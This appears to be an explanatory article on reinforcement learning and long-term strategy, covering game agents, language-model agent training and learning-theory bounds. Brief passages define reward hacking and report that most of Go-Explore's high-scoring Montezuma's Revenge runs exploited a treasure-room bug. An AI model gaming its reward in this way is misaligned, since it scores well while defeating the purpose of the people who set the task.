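# Reward-driven agents and long-term strategy: from short experiments to real-world autonomy

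## What is a reward-driven agent, and what is a long-term strategy?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts and receives a numerical reward. A training procedure then changes the agent so that it will get more reward in future. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, names two features that distinguish RL from other machine learning. The agent has to find the right actions by trial and error, because nobody tells it what they are. Its actions can also change the next situation and, through it, every later reward, so the benefit of a good decision may come much later.

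The delay can be very long. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that beat the world champions at a team video game in which one match takes about 20,000 moves. Yet agents put in charge of a business or a research project still often fail, even though running a small shop looks simpler than playing against professionals. Explaining this gap requires some terms, which the example of a shop can illustrate.

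### The vocabulary of RL

Suppose an agent runs a shop that sells drinks and snacks. The *state* of the shop is everything that affects what happens next, including the stock, the cash, the supplier's real costs and the plans of a rival about to open across the street. The agent never sees all of this. Its *observation* is the part it does see, such as the sales log, the bank balance and a few emails. It takes an *action*, such as ordering forty cans of cola or raising a price. The rule it uses to choose actions is its *policy*, which in modern systems is usually a neural network. After the action, the shop enters a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which here is the day's profit.

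An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. A simulated shop might trade for 365 days, then restart with its original cash and empty shelves. As Sutton and Barto define it, each episode begins independently of how the previous one ended, so a bankruptcy in one run does not affect the next. They call activity with no natural end a "continuing task", and a real shop is closer to that.

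The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state onwards. A day's reward can be low when the return and value are high, or the reverse. On the day of a large delivery, the shop makes a loss because the agent has just paid the supplier, but the value of the state is high because the shelves are full and summer is coming. An agent trained on each day's profit alone would learn to stop ordering.

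The reward is also the only definition of the goal that training uses. If the agent finds a way to score well that defeats the owner's purpose (researchers call this reward hacking), training reinforces it like any other high-scoring behavior.

### Discounting: how much the future counts

A plain sum of rewards breaks down for a shop that never closes. A profit of one dollar a day for ever adds up to infinity, and so does a profit of two dollars a day, which leaves no ground for preferring the second. The usual remedy is to give later rewards less weight:

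$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here G is the discounted return from step t, each R is a reward, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Each additional step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more farsighted.

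When γ is close to 1, small changes in it have very large effects. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight (0.99 to the power of 1,000), so a gain of a million dollars counts for about 43 dollars today. With γ = 0.9997, the same reward keeps about 74%, and the million counts for about 740,000 dollars. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, which lengthened the time over which a future reward loses half its weight from 46 seconds of play to five minutes.

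Suppose the agent running the shop acts once a day and is offered a freezer that costs 600 dollars now and brings in 5 dollars a day forever, starting tomorrow. The freezer pays for itself in 120 days. At γ = 0.99, the future income is worth 5 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 495 dollars, which is less than the price, so an agent that maximises its return will turn the freezer down. At γ = 0.9997, with nothing else changed, the same income is worth more than 16,000 dollars, and the agent will buy the freezer.

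How far ahead a given γ reaches in real time depends on how long each step lasts. A common rule of thumb puts the reach at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 100 steps for 0.99 and about 3,300 for 0.9997. Sutton and Barto point out that steps can be any successive stages of decision, not only fixed intervals of real time. A reach of 100 steps is more than three months for an agent that sets prices once a day, but less than two hours for one that adjusts them every minute.

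### What makes a strategy long-term

Half of what "long-term strategy" means here is giving something up now for a gain that arrives much later, as in buying the freezer. OpenAI saw this in its Dota 2 agent, which gave up gold it could have collected at once to group its characters, attack the enemy's towers and gain control of the map.

The other half of strategy is revising the plan as evidence comes in. If July passes and nobody buys ice cream, a good shopkeeper sells the freezer or fills it with something else. A shopkeeper shows patience but little strategy by signing a lease and then sticking to the same plan through six months of falling sales.

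The agent can make this kind of revision without further training. Berner and colleagues define their policy as a function from the *history* of observations to probabilities over actions. The network can therefore respond differently to a bad July than to a good one without changing, provided that it has observed July's sales and that training has prepared it for such a history. Whether an agent can also improve its policy while it runs the shop is a separate, harder question.

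### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least three quantities.

*Episode length* is the number of steps in an episode. A Dota 2 match has 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on language-model agents, uses "horizon" in nearly this sense, to mean the number of sequential decisions or actions a task requires.

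The *planning horizon* is how far ahead consequences still affect the agent's choices. Berner and colleagues compute it as H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the duration of one step (0.133 seconds in their system). The longest horizons they tried were six to twelve minutes of play. A match lasts around 45 minutes, so even the agent with the longest horizon gave substantial weight to only about the next quarter of a match.

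*Human working time* is how long a task would take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used it to define a model's "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts. It measures difficulty, and METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at that success rate. People often misread it as the time for which an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

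A task in the shop can be long by one of the three measures and short by another. An agent that compares its cola price with a rival's every minute for a year takes 525,600 steps. If it looks no further than the next sale, its planning horizon is minutes, and the human working time is a few seconds per comparison. Signing a ten-year lease is a single step, but judging it well requires a planning horizon of years and might take a person a week of analysis.

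### How developers build language-model agents

OpenAI Five began with random parameters and no human data, and in its first games its characters walked aimlessly around the map. By contrast, nearly all the agents people now try out on businesses and research projects are language models, which go through RL late in their training.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a current open model with 550 billion parameters, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining uses no reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classes it as behaviour cloning, meaning imitation of what people have written.

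Developers then narrow the training towards the work they want done. Several leading coding models go through what *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) calls midtraining, a stage of training on hundreds of billions of tokens of long texts suited to agent work. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. Too much supervised fine-tuning can reduce what the model later gains from RL.

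The RL stage uses *verifiable rewards*, meaning rewards computed by an automatic check. On a programming task, for example, the model earns the reward if its code passes a unit test, a small program that checks whether the code does what it should. NVIDIA ran this stage on a wide mix of environments, including reasoning, coding, chat and agent tasks. It also trained more than ten specialist models separately and used them as teachers for the final model.

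Zhang and colleagues formally describe how this kind of training has changed. In earlier RL on language models, an episode was a single step in which the model responded to a prompt and received a score, so there were no later rewards to discount. In their newer formulation, an agent takes many steps, sees only part of the state, and tries to maximise a discounted return like the one above. Some of its actions are plain text that leaves the outside world unchanged, such as a draft plan for the summer. Others are tool calls, which fetch information or change something, such as placing an order with the supplier. The reward may come only when the task is complete, or the developers may add smaller rewards for progress along the way.

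The last component is the *harness*, the software that surrounds the model and lets it act repeatedly. It runs the loop of observation and action, executes tool calls, stores and retrieves notes, and retries after a failure. It matters in a shop because a year of sales records and emails may not fit into the text a model can process at once, so the harness has to select what to keep. Chen and colleagues find that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so any result for an agent depends on both the model and the harness.

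A language model agent differs from an agent trained from scratch, such as OpenAI Five, in two ways. First, it has already learned about things like invoices, suppliers and hot summers from text before it earns its first reward, and its owner can state the goal in words. Second, it is usually used for a job other than the ones it trained on, whereas OpenAI Five trained on Dota 2 and then played Dota 2.

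One can estimate OpenAI Five's planning horizon from its discount factor, γ. A language model, however, can write a five-year plan whatever discount factor its developers used, because people have written such plans. Whether it will then act on the plan has to be tested, because it can't be predicted from any single training parameter.

### Laboratory tasks and open environments

The settings also differ. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine obstacles to using RL on real systems. It contrasts those systems with a perfect simulator, in which the agent sees everything, there are no delays and bad actions have no consequences.

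METR makes a similar list for its own test tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Code scores the tasks automatically, they involve no other agents, few of them penalize a single mistake, and their environments mostly don't change unless the agent acts. METR also rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors typical of real work. The average task had 3.2 factors, and none had more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

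The table shows two ends of a range, and many cases fall between them. Dota 2, for example, has the resets and clear goal of a laboratory task, but also hidden information and human opponents.

| | Typical laboratory task | Open environment, such as a real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | A fresh start after every episode, as often as training needs | No restart; debts and reputation carry over |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds to hours, from an automatic check | Often weeks, months or years |
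| Clarity of the goal | One score, fixed in advance | Several aims, partly unwritten and sometimes in conflict |
| Visibility | Most of what matters is in the files or on the screen | Much is hidden, including other people's plans |
| Stability | Little changes unless the agent acts | Prices, tastes and rules change on their own |
| Other actors | None, or opponents bound by the rules of a game | Customers, suppliers and rivals with aims of their own |
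| Cost of mistakes | A lower score, then another attempt | Lost money, trust or safety, sometimes for good |

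## How did agents learn long-term strategy in games?

The hope that RL can train agents for long real-world tasks rests largely on results in games between 2013 and 2025. In each, an agent learned to make decisions whose benefits came hundreds or thousands of steps later. Researchers gave the agents varying amounts of help, which matters for judging what the agents learned.

### Atari games and the problem of the first reward

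In 2013 the AI company DeepMind introduced DQN (short for deep Q-network), an agent that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, from the images on the screen. Its reward came from the game's score. DQN used a neural network to estimate the return from each joystick action. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tried a random one in case it worked better. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* rates DQN on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional games tester, and DQN exceeded 100% on a number of games.

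The agent scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a pyramid full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that it trained for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, take a second ladder down, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to a key. Random actions almost never produce that sequence, and an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that later agents of the same general type still failed to finish the first level after up to 22 billion frames, or almost 12 years of play.

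Other researchers added a reward for reaching unfamiliar places, which raised the best average score to about 11,500. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that such agents lost track of promising places. Once a route is no longer new, the agent gets no extra reward for following it again, and the random actions it takes to explore knock it off course on the way back.

The program Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and counts screens with the same small image as the same situation. It then picks a situation from the archive, returns to it exactly, takes up to 100 random actions and stores anything new. This stage uses no neural network. Once the program has found high-scoring sequences of actions, a second stage trains a network to match or beat their scores while the game's timing varies at random. Training starts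 near the end of a sequence, and the starting point moves back as the network improves.

An episode in these tests could last 400,000 frames, or 100,000 actions. The trained networks averaged 43,763 points, against 34,900 for human experts. When the researchers built in some knowledge of the game, such as which room the character is in, the average rose to 666,474. The exploration stage finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs, after 640 million frames on average. In 51 of those 57 runs, the highest-scoring sequence of actions exploited a bug that keeps the player in a treasure room where valuable gems keep appearing. The researchers discarded those sequences before the second stage.

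Go-Explore returned to earlier situations by loading a saved copy of the game, but a real business can't be restored to an earlier state. A follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), reported better-than-human scores on every Atari game that was still unsolved. It also tested a version that learns to find its own way back to earlier situations, so it can handle randomness during training.

### AlphaZero: one reward, at the end

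In chess the reward comes only at the end of the game, but every game ends in a win or a draw, however badly the players play. DeepMind's AlphaZero used this through *self-play*, in which the agent plays both sides and learns from the results.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. For any position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability for each move (**p**) and a forecast of the final result (v). Before each move in training, the program used the network to guide 800 simulated continuations, and the continuations it explored most gave an improved set of move probabilities (**π**). After the game it adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

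$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is the actual result. The first term pulls the forecast towards what happened, the second pulls the network's instincts towards the conclusions of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. As the forecasts improve, a position on move 20 acquires a value long before anybody has won.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million of Go, starting from random moves in all three. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, it won 28 and drew 72. It beat the shogi champion Elmo 90 to 8, with two draws, and an earlier DeepMind program for Go 60 to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, calls it the first program to be both general and strong. AlphaZero had the great advantage of having the exact rules,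 which it used to look ahead during play as well as in training.

### OpenAI Five: 20,000 steps and many hand-made rewards

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, gather gold and fight over a map mostly hidden from them until one team destroys the other's main building. OpenAI Five chose its actions directly from its network, without searching through future positions.

Self-play solved the problem of finding it a suitable opponent. A beginner who plays only champions loses whatever he does, so the results tell him little about which of his moves were better. A champion who plays only beginners has the same trouble in reverse. An agent that plays itself wins about half the time at every level of skill, so small improvements show up in the results. Berner and colleagues used the newest version on both sides in 80% of matches. In the other 20% it faced an older version, because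 an agent that meets only itself can forget how to beat other styles of play. The system chose past version i with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i), where q_i is a quality score. Whenever the newest agent beat that version, the score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. Old versions that had become easy to beat soon stopped appearing as opponents.

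OpenAI also raised the discount factor as the agent improved, which lengthened the planning horizon from 60 seconds to 840 over the run. The researchers expected long-range planning to be useful only to an agent that already played well. In a separate experiment, they took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the original agent rose, though the gains shrank at the longest horizons.

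Most of the reward did not wait for the end of the match. Winning earned 5 points. Destroying an enemy barracks earned 6, a tower between 2.25 and 4.5, and each unit of gold 0.006, while a hero's death cost 1. OpenAI chose these values at the start from its staff's knowledge of the game and hardly changed them. Three adjustments kept them from distorting play too badly:

- Each hero's reward was reduced by the average reward of the enemy team, so that one side's gain was the other's loss.
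- All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play. Heroes grow so powerful late in a match that training would otherwise have neglected the opening.
- Heroes at first kept most of the reward for their own actions, and by the end of training shared everything equally with their team.

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts controlled which items it bought, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and the courier that delivers purchases. At each step, the agent received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, so it didn't have to interpret the screen.

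The agent trained on Dota 2 for 180 days, spread over ten months from June 2018. It processed roughly two million steps of play every two seconds, for a total of tens of thousands of years of play. In August 2018 it lost both of its matches against professional players at The International, the game's main tournament. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

A few days later OpenAI let the public play it, to see whether unusual tactics would expose a weakness. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those games, the win rate is still 99%. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, some of which beat it more than once. The public found very little weakness, but had only four days to look.

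### AlphaStar: when playing yourself is not enough

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army while most of the map is hidden. A match takes thousands of actions. Plain self-play was not enough because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent can keep beating its latest version without improving overall.

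DeepMind trained agents in a league. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), *main agents* trained to win against themselves and every other agent in the league. *Main exploiters* trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) points out that the exploiters also served as a curriculum, because the main agents faced a changing series of opponents that targeted their current weaknesses.

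Unlike AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. Each of its agents played up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), and AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. It reached the top rank, Grandmaster, only when it started from imitation.

### DreamerV3: a diamond in twelve instalments

Minecraft has no opponent to learn from. Players explore a randomly generated world, and to find a diamond they must first make a sequence of tools, each needed for the next. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which describes a later agent in the same series, reports that this takes a practised human about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

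Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a hand-designed sequence of lessons, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025). Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of each action, and then practises on those predictions. Each episode lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes. The agent earned +1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode, from a log to the diamond, plus a tiny reward for gaining health and a tiny penalty for losing it. Training took 100 million steps, or 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

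The agent found at least one diamond in all ten training runs. At the end of training, however, it found one in only 0.4% of episodes. The researchers had also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that acts partly at random struggles to hold a key down.

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 used a discount factor of 0.997, which gives a planning horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds. A reward 2,000 steps away keeps a quarter of one percent of its weight, so a diamond 20 minutes away gave the agent practically no reason to chop wood; it chopped wood because wood itself earned a point. The list of 12 rewarded items supplied the long-term plan, but the agent still had to work out how to get from each item to the next, sometimes by collecting several of the same thing.

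### What made the successes possible

All of these agents could practise on a scale that would be impossible in a real business. OpenAI ran its Dota 2 matches at only about half normal speed, but it ran a huge number at once, on up to 172,800 processor cores. AlphaZero finished its 44 million chess games in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 games a second. Losing also did little harm, since a game used only some electricity and the next one started afresh.

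The rules also either stayed the same or, when they changed, were available for the agent to train on. Dota 2's publisher changed the game several times during training, and OpenAI moved its agent to a new version eight days before the match against OG. OpenAI could keep training the agent on each new version, and where possible it phased changes in gradually so that the agent did not lose its skills. An agent running a shop has no copy of its new situation to practise in when a supplier goes bankrupt.

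Finally, games such as chess have a clear result, which was useful even when agents trained on rewards other than winning. An OpenAI engineer found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Training had not produced this improvement, apparently because it barely changed the hand-made rewards. OpenAI could detect it only because it could also count wins.

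### Did the agents learn strategy?

AlphaZero is the best evidence that agents learned long-term strategy in games. In one of its published chess games against Stockfish, it gave up a bishop for a pawn on move 30 and won on move 52. Nobody had told it what a bishop was worth or when to give one up. It also discovered the 12 most common human openings on its own.

Early versions of OpenAI Five sought big fights and could not recover if they fell behind. Later versions learned to avoid fights when they were losing and collect resources instead. OpenAI trained small networks to predict, from the agent's internal state, which buildings each hero was about to help destroy. In the first game against OG, the predicted chance that two heroes would help destroy one tower rose as they attacked it and dropped to zero when enemy heroes chased them away. This suggests that the agent had a plan but does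 not prove it, because a good spectator might have made the same predictions from watching the game.

OpenAI could have supplied the strategy through its hand-made rewards. To test their effect, the company ran a smaller experiment that rewarded only winning and losing, with a planning horizon of an hour. The agent learned far more slowly, but it consistently beat a hand-written program that could defeat beginners, and it coordinated its fights late in the game. So an agent can learn at least some teamwork from the final result alone.

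However, the agents had help with the decisions that most resemble running a business. In Dota 2, players invest mainly by buying items with gold, and a script did this for the agent. AlphaStar's choice of what to build drew on statistics from human games. DreamerV3 had a list of items to obtain, and AlphaZero could consult a perfect model of the game before every move. Mastery of one game also has limits. People later found ways to beat superhuman Go programs, and DQN's skills in one Atari game did not carry over to others.

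On balance, the games show that RL can produce real strategy, including sacrifices that nobody programmed, but the evidence covers only worlds that an agent can replay millions of times. Berner and colleagues similarly expected their methods to work on any continuous contest between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies could run at once.

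## Why does learning from reward need so much experience when tasks are long?

As in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can't learn from reward until it earns one, and even then it is hard to tell from a reward what the agent did right. Both problems can grow with the length of the task, exponentially in the worst case. How fast they grow depends largely on what the agent can see along the way, how it explores and what it already knows.

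### The combination lock

Imagine a lock that opens after 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. The agent gets a reward only when the lock opens, so until then it can't tell a right choice from a wrong one. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, so an agent that guesses at random needs about that many episodes on average. At AlphaZero's pace of nearly 1,400 games a second, that would take 25 years.

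If the agent instead gets a small reward for every correct choice, it can keep the choices that worked and guess only the next one. A guess is right one time in four, so each choice takes four guesses on average and the whole lock takes about 80. Adding ten more choices to the lock would require about 40 more guesses from this agent, but about a million times as many episodes from the agent with a single reward at the end.

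A cleverer algorithm would hardly help with the single reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any learning algorithm there is a problem with A actions and H steps per episode on which it needs at least

$$H\left(\lceil A^H/2\rceil - 1\right)$$

steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy. For the lock, that means trying half of all the combinations, or about 550 billion episodes.

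The lock becomes easy again if the agent can see how far it has got, even without extra reward. Suppose a wrong choice visibly jams the lock until the next episode. The agent can then be in 21 situations: 20 in which all its choices so far were right, and one in which the lock has jammed. With four actions in each, there are 84 combinations of situation and action. An agent that seeks out combinations it hasn't tried will learn about at least one more per episode, so it needs at most 84 episodes.

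An agent that explores at random would still need about a trillion, because it doesn't use what it sees to decide where to look next. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) note in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that methods that simply mix in random actions can take exponentially long to learn. The usual alternative in theoretical work is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The agent assumes that anything it has rarely tried is as good as the evidence still allows, then picks the action that looks best under that assumption. If the action turns out to be worse than assumed, the agent learns this from the result and lowers its estimate.

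### What the theory guarantees

Theorists often measure the cost of learning as *regret*, which is the return an agent loses because it doesn't yet know the best policy:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^*(s_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\right)$$

Here K is the number of episodes and s_k is the starting state of episode k. V* is the expected return of the best possible policy, and V^{π_k} is the expected return of the policy the agent used in episode k. For a shop, regret is the profit lost over all the years of learning.

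Azar and colleagues studied problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. They prove that their optimistic algorithm keeps regret, with high probability, to the order of

$$\sqrt{HSAT} + H^2S^2A + H\sqrt{T}$$

where T = KH is the total number of steps, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Once T exceeds H³S³A (and SA is at least H), the first term dominates. It then matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Theorists call such a guarantee *minimax*.

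Suppose a simplified shop has ten levels of stock, ten levels of cash and ten seasons, which makes S = 1,000 states, and the agent picks one of A = 10 actions each day. Dividing the first term by K gives a regret of H√(SA/K) per episode. Since an episode can earn at most H, the agent loses a fraction √(SA/K) of the maximum. Reducing this loss to 10% requires K = 100 × SA, or about a million simulated years.

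This result does not depend on the length of the year. However, the simple formula only applies once T exceeds H³S³A, which for this shop means more than a quadrillion years. Until then, the other terms matter, and they grow with the length of the year.

Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, removed most of that dependence. They assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, however long the episode is. Other researchers had conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes must then grow in proportion to H. A 2020 result refuted this, but its algorithm was far too slow to use. Zhang, Ji and Du's algorithm runs in reasonable time and finds a policy within ε of the best after about

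$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^2A}{\epsilon}$$

episodes, multiplied by factors that grow only with logarithms, including the logarithm of H. For comparison, they put the cost of Azar and colleagues' algorithm at (SA + H)/ε² + S²AH/ε. Their own leading term, SA/ε², is also what an agent needs when its decisions have no later consequences at all, as when a website picks an advertisement for each visitor. Theorists call these "horizon-free" results.

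These guarantees assume that the agent sees the state, so they don't contradict the trillion episodes for the lock. If the agent sees only its own past choices, each sequence of choices counts as a separate state. The number of states, S, then reaches hundreds of billions, and the theory guarantees no improvement over guessing.

The results also count episodes rather than time. A ten-year lease takes ten years to play out, even if the agent needs no more leases to learn from than it would need one-year contracts. The results assume, too, that the same rules hold at every step. If the rules can differ between steps, regret has to grow by a factor of √H, according to Zhang and colleagues, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to H.

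Longer tasks also tend to involve more distinct situations, which makes S larger. A real shop has far more than 1,000 states, and the agent can't see many of them. Theory offers limited help here. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings. The monograph concentrates on problems with a finite number of states that the algorithm treats separately, and even for these, researchers settled several of the main questions only recently.

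### The effective horizon

The theory above describes agents that explore optimistically, but most practical agents explore more or less at random. The worst-case theorem implies that they should often fail on long tasks, yet they master many games. Laidlaw and colleagues investigated what distinguishes the games these agents master from the ones they don't.

The researchers collected 155 deterministic problems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen set of games, and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. For every problem, they listed all the states, sometimes tens of millions, so that they could calculate the best policy exactly.

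In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent could act perfectly by choosing, at each step, the action that would lead to the highest average return if it played at random from then on. Within five million steps, PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, solved 80 of these problems but only 15 of the other 51.

To turn this into a measure, Laidlaw and colleagues devised a simple algorithm. At each step of the episode it does the following:

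1. It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence it plays at random to the end of the episode, m times, and averages the returns.
3. It fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

With H steps and A actions, this takes H²Aᵏm steps of experience, which one can rewrite as

$$H^2A^{E}, \qquad E = k + \log_A m$$

The *effective horizon* is the smallest E for which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It takes the place of the full length H, which applies in the worst case. The two are about equal in the lock with one reward at the end, but the effective horizon is only a few steps when each correct choice is rewarded.

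Learning time stays just as short if the agent earns a point for each correct choice but receives all the points together at the end. A correct first choice still raises the average final score by one point, and the agent can detect this difference after enough random attempts. So a late reward can be fairly easy to learn from if a good early decision improves the result even when the agent plays badly afterwards.

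Suppose an agent learns to run a shop, starting with random actions. It could learn to choose a busy location, because that helps even an unskilled owner. But an expensive bread oven pays off only for an owner who can bake, buy flour and set prices, so the agent would at first learn to avoid the oven and might never find out what it was worth.

The effective horizon predicted the results of real algorithms fairly well. Across the problems that PPO solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual amounts of experience was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. For DQN, the figures were 0.74 and 0.15. A typical prediction was still off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. The effective horizon also correctly predicted whether PPO would solve a problem at all 86% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes".

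For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives a requirement of about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective horizon for this task is at most 10.2.

The measure was worse at predicting how much extra rewards along the way would help. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, and an older measure did better for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that their analysis covers only deterministic problems, requires a complete table of states, and leaves out an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. So an owner couldn't calculate the effective horizon of a real shop, but the reasoning behind it still applies.

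The definition also works with any starting policy other than random play, such as a pretrained language model. Suppose pretraining lets an agent make each choice in the lock correctly 90% of the time. It opens the lock in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of episodes, so it earns a reward about once in eight attempts instead of once in a trillion. For a lock with 200 choices, the same agent would succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Pretraining can make exploration manageable on tasks up to a certain length, but on much longer ones rewards are again very rare.

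### How much information does a reward carry?

Even an agent that succeeds often may learn slowly, because a pass-or-fail reward carries little information. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford quantifies this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) by comparing how much a language model can learn from each token in pretraining and in RL.

A model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token in pretraining, because that is how much information it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. For most of pretraining, the model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token adds only about 3 bits. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

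In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single yes or no. If it passes with probability p, the result carries on average

$$I(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. At a pass rate of 99%, or of 1%, it is only 0.08 bits, because the result is hardly ever a surprise.

Reasoning models of 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so one bit of feedback per problem comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For METR's longer software tasks, Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model wrote about a million tokens per attempt. At that length, pretraining, with 3 bits per token, would provide more than a million times as much information per token.

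The formula also accounts for the number of attempts needed to open the lock. The combination contains 40 bits, since each of its 20 choices has four options and so takes 2 bits. A random attempt succeeds once in 1.1 trillion times, so its result provides about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits on average. Dividing 40 by that figure gives about a trillion attempts, as before. By contrast, the result of guessing a single choice, which is right one time in four, provides 0.81 bits on average.

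Developers face the same effect in practice. A common training method has the model attempt each problem several times, then compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem. If the attempts all pass or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports better final results from leaving such problems out of each batch, and from permanently dropping any problem the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

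This makes it harder to train a very reliable agent. Ord notes that raising a success rate above 99% may require training on tasks the agent nearly always completes, which provide the least information.

### Does the missing information matter?

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a careless comment on a web forum counts towards the pretraining total but helps with almost nothing, whereas knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful.

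Partial credit can also raise the maximum information a score carries. A score with 32 equally likely levels would carry 5 bits, compared with at most 1 for pass or fail, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Other methods spread the credit for one result across the steps that led to it.

The ceiling also applies only to learning from the reward. DreamerV3's world model, for example, could learn from every frame of Minecraft, even in episodes where the agent found no diamond. A language-model agent running a shop sees many sales figures and error messages, but the usual RL training uses them only through the final reward.

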